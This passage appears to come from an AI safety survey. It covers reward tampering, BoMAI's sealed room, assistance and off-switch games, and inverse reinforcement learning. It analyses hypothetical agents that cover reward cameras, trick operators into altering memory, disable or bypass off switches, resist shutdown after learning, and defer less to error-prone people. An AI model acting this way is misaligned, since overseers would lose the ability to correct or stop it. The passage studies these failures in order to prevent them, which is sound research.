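Some objections accept that the agent wants reward and look for a way to stop it. Trainers might cover the camera a few times and press a button to signal that those readings don't count. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis then needs only a small amendment, which is that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such amendments might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this. Another idea is to have other AI systems guard against the agent. If the guards also maximize reward, though, a more capable agent could offer them maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse.

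Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection. In much of reinforcement learning, the training process uses reward to adjust a neural network so that behaviour that led to reward becomes more likely, but the network need not represent reward or have it as a goal. The podcast's interviewers compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where none of the dogs knows about the selection. Turner later specified that the essay concerns "model-free" methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning through a world model. That excludes AIXI, which explicitly calculates expected reward.

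Cohen replied in the Hear This Idea interview that a system facing new tasks after training must treat some of its observations as evidence about what to do. This evidence might be the score in a new video game, or a user telling an assistant "perfect, that's great". Whatever the evidence is called, it arrives through a physical channel that the system can interfere with. Cohen also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

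This reply is strongest for systems that must work out their goals as they go. A system trained for one fixed task may simply pursue that task, in which case Cohen's third assumption fails. The reply also doesn't show that training produces the long planning horizon that makes a takeover worthwhile.

Human evolution might seem to be a counterexample, since natural selection favored genetic fitness, yet few people make fitness their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually lived. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could simulate such a situation and correct the policy in advance. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking in AI systems. It also warns against focusing on reward alone, because a system might instead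 seek reinforcement for each individual action, or seek to be deployed regardless of its reward.

### Replacing reward with utility

If the reward channel causes the problem, a designer could remove it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI by replacing the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function u over whole histories of actions and observations, and the agent maximizes the expected value of u. Because a history records the agent's own actions, the designer can give a low utility to every history in which the agent covers the camera, whereas a reward would arrive through the covered camera. The problem would return if u depended only on camera readings.

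Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose a button pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and the agent doesn't discount the future. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function u is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make a negligible difference to utility.

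Designers must also decide how the agent should treat hypotheses that stop making predictions at some point. This is usually interpreted as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing predictions as ignorance and assuming the worst continuation. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end means death, with no further reward, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in this example. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent switches to it and accepts the risk of ending the interaction.

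The harder problem is choosing u. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should spread its belief over many utility functions and score each history h by the weighted average

Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the sum runs over the candidate functions U. The history then serves as evidence about which function is right. But the designer still has to supply the rule for weighing that evidence, and under a bad rule the agent could gain by producing evidence for a function that is easy to satisfy. The next section takes up proposals for learning the function from people. None of this removes instrumental goals, since energy and freedom from interference are useful for most utility functions.

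### BoMAI and the sealed room

Another remedy is to keep the reward but remove the benefit of taking over the world to get it. Shortening the agent's horizon helps, because a one-step test takes up a large share of the time that matters to an agent that cares only about the next five steps. Cohen notes that this isn't quite enough, because an agent that maximizes reward "in the next hour" might gain by breaking the clock.

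*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types observations and rewards and reads the agent's text on a screen. BoMAI acts in episodes and maximizes reward only for the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward, so BoMAI's rewards for the episode are fixed before it could affect the outside world.

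In most episodes, BoMAI plans with whichever world model has the highest posterior probability. In the others, a human mentor chooses its actions. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn, up to 1, and falls to zero over time. If the true world model and the mentor's true policy are both among BoMAI's hypotheses, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, but they haven't proved this.

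The room alone doesn't make BoMAI safe, because a version of the camera problem remains. BoMAI might suppose that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding, rather than the number the operator typed. Both hypotheses fit the data as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI believed the first, it would have a reason to trick the operator into getting someone to alter that cell after the operator leaves the room.

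To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues adjust the prior. Each world model has limited memory for computing what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for the time between episodes. A model that uses ℓ memory cells during episodes gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, twenty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. The penalty favors models in which the outside world does not change until the door opens.

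A world model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode helped to cause. The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during episodes than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption). Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

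Intuitively, modelling a room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues offer loose empirical support from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, where memory use among above-median programs increased with the size of the environment. This evidence is far too weak to show that every accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one.

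The theorem also holds only in the limit. A smaller β lowers the prior weight of the true model as well as the others, which may slow learning. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Even a BoMAI with no outside goals would be rewarded for convincing answers, including wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable because the operators can, in a later episode, ask for the best argument against a proposal. That seems right as long as the operators find the error before acting on the answer. The design removes BoMAI's incentive to harm the outside world, but acting on a persuasive, mistaken proposal could still cause accidental harm.

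BoMAI is too impractical to use, but *MONA* (2025) describes a more practical training method that also optimizes over short horizons and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. One of its test environments is a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. With two boxes, an agent that blocks the camera first can earn two points instead of one, minus a small penalty per step. The approval in this test came from a policy that already solved the intended task perfectly, an advantage that people supervising a more capable agent would lack.

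## Does uncertainty about human values make an agent defer to people?

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Russell and several colleagues at Berkeley suggested removing this reason by leaving the machine unsure of its goal. If its only goal is to give a person what they want, and it doesn't know exactly what that is, then the person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine is about to make a mistake. The argument is valid in a simple model, and most of the debate is about how far it holds in more realistic ones.

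### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the idea. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. If the machine adopted this function as its own, then after watching a person get their morning coffee it would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to get the coffee.

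Their model, now usually called an *assistance game*, has two players, a person and a machine. It consists of:

- a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a parameter θ that describes what the person wants, and a reward function that depends on θ, the state and both actions;
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know;
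- a discount factor for later rewards.

θ is drawn at random at the start, and only the person sees it. At each step the person and the machine act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward. The machine's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so unlike in the camera example, there is no reward signal for it to take control of. It has to learn θ from what the person does.

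Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem of finding the best pair of policies reduces to planning by a single agent that cannot see θ. The machine then needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ, although the planning can still be very hard.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, more than the 1.00 from one of each. But after seeing two staples the machine would make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from what the machine does next. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one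 of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

People who know a machine is learning from them therefore have reason to behave differently from how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes. The next section discusses whether behaviour reveals values at all.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to a single decision. A machine is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off (which has utility 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the machine off.

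Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the machine's beliefs. A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive before the machine acts.

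Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the machine waits, the person blocks the action in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The machine therefore waits, even though the action has a 90% chance of being good.

This depends on the machine treating the off switch as evidence about U. If lightning switched the machine off with probability p, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 7 × (1 − p), and the machine would do better to protect itself. When a rational person controls the switch, the machine is *corrigible*, meaning it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, although nobody has programmed it to obey.

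### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

| Choice | Person never errs | Person errs 10% of the time | Person errs 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.9 | 6.25 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

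If e is above 2/11, or about 18%, the machine prefers to bypass the person. Of the 11 points in the formula, 9 come from good actions the person wrongly blocks and 2 from bad actions the person wrongly allows. So this machine bypasses people mainly because it expects them to be too cautious.

The more confident a machine is, the less human error it takes to stop it deferring. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will act alone if the human errs 2% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking and will act without consulting anyone who might object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. That seems right for a toddler, but an overconfident machine would apply the same reasoning to competent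 adults.

When the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving rises with U, so it measures how well the person tells good actions from bad. C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine waits when Δ is positive, which is more likely if the machine is very uncertain and the person is discerning.

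A designer could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy signal of the person's preference, this strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the machine less useful. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, because a machine that has too little information about what people want will often propose the wrong action.

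### A mistake in the machine's design

The theorem assumes that the machine has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programmer makes an error. In one game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely preferences the person has. There is a 10% chance that the machine's reward function contains a sign error, so that it values the bad outcome at +54.

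A faulty machine chooses the risky action whatever the person says, because it values the action at 2 or more under either hypothesis. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all games. No outcome gives the person more than 2, so they can't gain on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because by its own estimates the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

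The person does better if the machine is hard-coded to obey the switch. They can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty machine can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the person again expects a loss. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes a sound machine shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit. A later section discusses preferences designed to ensure shutdown without relying on uncertainty about values.

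Carey's faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, but none of its hypotheses is true, so realizability fails. As a safeguard, Smitha Milli and colleagues propose having the machine obey orders for a trial period and act independently only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell two actions apart. Whichever of them the person orders, the machine records the same action, so its predictions look perfect and it passes the trial. It then always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the machine will ignore every order to shut down.

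These games show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be, since Carey chose the error and its probability. They are still a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people need an off switch most when something in the design has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify. It should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors, and the machine should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the assistance-game framework.

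### When the machine has finished learning

A second objection is that the uncertainty may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley. In its example, a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

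The institute's argument, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a machine defers to people only while it has something to learn from them. Once it has learned everything it can by watching them, it has no further reason to let them stop it. A machine that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

Suppose the person in the earlier example errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 7.9. The machine might instead disable the switch, study the person until it knows U, and then decide. This is worth 9 minus the value lost by studying, so it beats waiting if that loss is below 1.1. The basic model excludes this option because the person's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list that as an important limitation.

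Giving the machine uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't make it defer to people. If nothing people do is evidence about what is valuable, then pressing the off switch isn't evidence either. The machine would average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that a machine that has finished learning will know what people want, provided that the true values are among its hypotheses and people's behaviour is enough to identify them. It would then resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake by the person's own standards. The danger arises when the machine has confidently learned the wrong thing, as in Carey's games. This answer seems correct, but it means that deference is least reliable when the designers have made a mistake. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled has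 an incentive to weaken people's power to override it, even if the goal is human welfare, whereas a well-calibrated agent that is unsure of its goal prefers to defer to rational people.

Even a machine that knew someone's utility function exactly might lack a fact about the world that the person knows. That would be a reason to keep the off switch, but the machine may also know things that the person doesn't.

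### Private information

In the basic game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the person knows which. The machine has code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

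| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the person says yes. The average payoff over both versions is 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best the two can do without talking to each other. So a machine can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even when they have exactly the same goals.

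The obvious remedy is for the machine to report what it knows. If it tells the person which type of code it has, the person can run the code only when it is compatible, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything it has observed.

Partial remedies are less dependable and can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a person who sees only the first digit does best with a machine that always waits, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the full version number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but only if the machine runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the machine one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

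The machine bypasses the person only when doing so raises their shared payoff. But that payoff may leave out things the person cares about, in which case bypassing the person to maximize it could do real harm. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur outside constructed examples, and their game has only one round. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. The proof requires four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

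### Preferences as messages

The original off-switch game also leaves out how the machine arrives at its beliefs about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it as a game of incomplete information in which chance chooses U. In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, objected that the machine in that version never learns the person's preferences and that an irrational person there tries to minimize their own utility. They use a signalling game instead, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. It has four steps:

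1. Chance picks the person's utility function and the random errors in their choices.
2. The person sends the machine a list of choices between pairs of options.
3. The machine uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over utility functions, and then compares the status quo with a new option.
4. The machine adopts the new option, keeps the status quo, or lets the person choose between them.

The machine might be helping a shop assistant decide whether to refund a customer at once or ask for the product back first. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that yields an estimate and a margin of error for every option. The person is more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in value. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following about letting the person choose:

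| | Machine is certain of the person's utilities | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | As good as the best alternative | Always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Never optimal | Optimal if the information gained outweighs the errors |

When people make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) first reported these results, which agree with those of the original game, but its machine's uncertainty comes from an actual learning method. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a machine that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty led to broadly similar decisions, although two only approximated the posterior.

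Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. People who have to choose between answers they can't compare may choose differently another time. Benavoli and colleagues show that such people will look irrational to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer to them.

If the model also includes a utility penalty for each message, a machine that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to a rational person. In the earlier numerical example, a penalty of 1 would lower the human error rate at which the machine starts bypassing the person from 2/11 to 1/11. With any penalty above 2, the machine wouldn't consult even a person who never errs.

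The machine is trying to maximize the same utility as the person, so the person has no incentive to lie about their preferences unless they can foresee their own mistake and compensate for it by misleading the machine. Benavoli and colleagues expect such deception to stop helping the person in repeated play, but they have not proved it. Their model doesn't address Carey's objection, because it assumes that both players know the correct prior and how error-prone the person is.

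### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player can see the plan for the house. They both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. The test houses did not appear in training.

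The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. PPO failed, probably because the rewards were too noisy. The assistant was rewarded for the player's actions as well as its own, and even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Early in training, the assistant mostly learned that placing blocks loses points, so it ended up building almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to keep the player from acting so that it can do the work itself.

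AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. With the same simulated player, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The player needed 158 actions with AssistanceZero and 200 when building alone.

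An assistant trained with a simulated player will help real people only if the simulated player resembles them. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Simulated players that simply maximized reward built much faster than these people and predicted their actions poorly. Simulated players that only imitated the recordings were too slow. The researchers chose one that combined imitation with planning, and used it to compare their assistant with two others. The first worked like an autocomplete tool, predicting what the player would do and doing it when confident. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

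| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of three helpers in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed a block or two from a wall it had built too high, it would remove the other extra blocks.

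This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants in a fairly complex setting, and the theory does recommend treating a correction as evidence about the goal. It is weaker evidence about safety. The assistant had no off switch to disable, and it trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its initial assumptions about what people might want were roughly right. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in a two-player game.

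They suggest extending the approach to language models. The chat messages would be the actions, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would gain nothing if the judge could detect the failure. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) tested deference more directly and over many steps instead of one. At each step, an agent with a fixed, possibly unsafe policy chooses whether to act or ask, while a human overseer chooses whether to trust it or check. The overseer can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the overseer does not lose by it. The proof assumes that asking is a burden and that a single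 function tracks how much either player gains or loses by changing policy. A designer has to set the rewards so that these assumptions hold.

In a small grid world, the agent's original route ran through lava that hadn't been there during its training. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's destination and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to check there, and the agent reached its destination safely. In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the overseer on tasks with vague instructions, where the agent might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced the number of safety violations, but because the overseer was a model, the test doesn't show how well the agent would work with a person.

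## Can human values be inferred from human behaviour?

A machine in an assistance game learns what a person wants by watching what the person does, so it needs a theory of how wants lead to actions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning, the study of this kind of inference, began as a way to model how people and animals learn and to give a machine a reward function that lets it perform a task well. The method has worked well in robotics, including for self-driving cars. A car only needs a reward function that makes it drive well, but a proof that a machine respects someone's values requires a reward function that describes what that person actually values.

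### Learning from choices

In Bayesian terms, the machine starts with a prior over reward functions and gets its likelihoods from a model of how people choose. Most researchers use the *Boltzmann model*, in which a person with reward function R chooses option c with probability

P(c | R) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

Here U(c) is the expected utility of option c under R, and the sum runs over all available options c′. β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. When the choice is one step in a longer plan, U(c) is the expected total discounted reward from taking c and acting optimally afterwards.

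Suppose a machine sees someone decide at 11 p.m. whether to go to bed or watch another episode of a series. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the episode is better for the person by one unit of utility, and that sleep is better by one unit. With β at 1, a person who values the episode more will watch it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and a person who values sleep more will watch it with probability 0.27. The person watches the episode, so the posterior probability that they value it more is

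0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further night of viewing multiplies the odds that the person prefers episodes to sleep by e, or about 2.7. After ten nights, the machine assigns this preference a probability above 99.99%. The person may still want the sleep and regret the choice every morning. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random noise that averages out over time, but many human mistakes are systematic. As the previous section explained, a machine this confident about a person's preferences has little reason to let the person overrule it.

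### Values and biases together

The machine could try to learn the person's biases along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine sees only the resulting policy. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

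Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. All of the following fit the late-night viewer:

| Planner | Reward function | What the person wants |
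|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts this way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they do |
| Anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything but what they do |
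| Human: plans sensibly but gives in to temptation at night | Higher for sleep than for episodes | Sleep |

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as the Solomonoff prior does. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains a program for it, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three pairs in the table are close to this minimum, since each needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra instructions.

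The human pair probably needs much more, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to quantify every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the human pair needs more, but they don't prove it.

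They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from the exact opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimize what it used to maximize leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. (The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short.)

This is a serious problem for a machine that has to act. If R and −R both fit the behaviour, the machine's regrets under R and −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is at least half that gap, whatever the machine does.

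### If the model of choice is right

Much more can be inferred if people really do follow the Boltzmann model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. It shows that two kinds of change to a reward function leave a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour the same.

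*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole sequence of moves, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can change.

The other kind of change alters the rewards for chance outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a courier's route leads to a quiet street or a crowded one with equal probability. The average reward is zero if the quiet street gives +2 and the crowded one −2, if both give 0, or if the quiet street gives −2 and the crowded one +2. The courier would choose the route equally often in all three cases.

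Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so a machine working in the same environment can ignore them. But if roadworks now make the route always lead to the crowded street, its value under the three reward functions is −2, 0 and +2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough of the environment's probabilities change, data from the old environment put essentially no limit on the reward function in the new one. This result applies when rewards depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

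A chooser who makes mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than a perfect one. Someone who never errs always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or far better. A Boltzmann chooser with β at 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is better by one unit and 95% of the time if it is better by three, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose it. This works only if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula.

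Further assumptions can remove the remaining ambiguity. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the data determine the reward function exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes a similar approach that fixes the reward for a chosen "anchor" action. Observing behaviour can't show whether such an assumption is true, because a false one can fit the behaviour equally well.

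### If the model is slightly wrong

No simple formula describes people exactly, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate showed that a machine that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee of a correct result if the assumption is at all wrong. A machine that assumes the Boltzmann model can tolerate more error. A wrong value of β doesn't change how it ranks policies, and it still infers a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. The late-night viewer doesn't meet this condition, because their most frequent choice is the wrong one.

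The machine also has to know how heavily the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these to have small effects, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not generally true. They measured the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. Any mistake about the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5, where the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

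A machine that assumes the wrong discount factor can choose the wrong outcome. If someone with a discount factor of 0.99 chooses a benefit worth 100 now as often as benefit X one step later, X is worth 100/0.99, or about 101. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.98 infers that X is worth about 102. If it can then immediately provide either X or something worth 101.5, it wrongly provides X. An error of about 1% in the value of X is enough to reverse this close comparison. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so mistakes of this size are likely.

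Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward function. But an error that large by their measure can matter little to the person. If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time and the machine records 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference, which is a total failure by their measure even though the person hardly cares which they get. Skalse and Abate accept that weaker guarantees might be possible with other measures of error or limits on the possible reward functions.

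Recent work has found other ways the model can fail. People often value one thing because it leads to another, such as money for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which human judgements slightly confuse means and ends, and a machine that learns from those judgements pursues the means and does much worse at achieving the end. Most methods also assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is good for them, and proves that their preferences can be inferred in some settings but not in others.

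### From one person to many

A machine that serves many people also has to combine their values. The best-known argument for how to do this is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the machine satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's:

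U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The proof uses the fact that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the machine must be too, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For each person and for the machine, the utility of a 50–50 gamble is halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. The machine's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

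The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone equally likely to be any of the people would choose equal weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a new argument for equal weights. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 for plan X and 0 for plan Y, while Ben's is 0 for X and 0.6 for Y. Equal weights favour X. Multiplying Ben's utilities by four represents the same preferences, but equal weights then favour Y.

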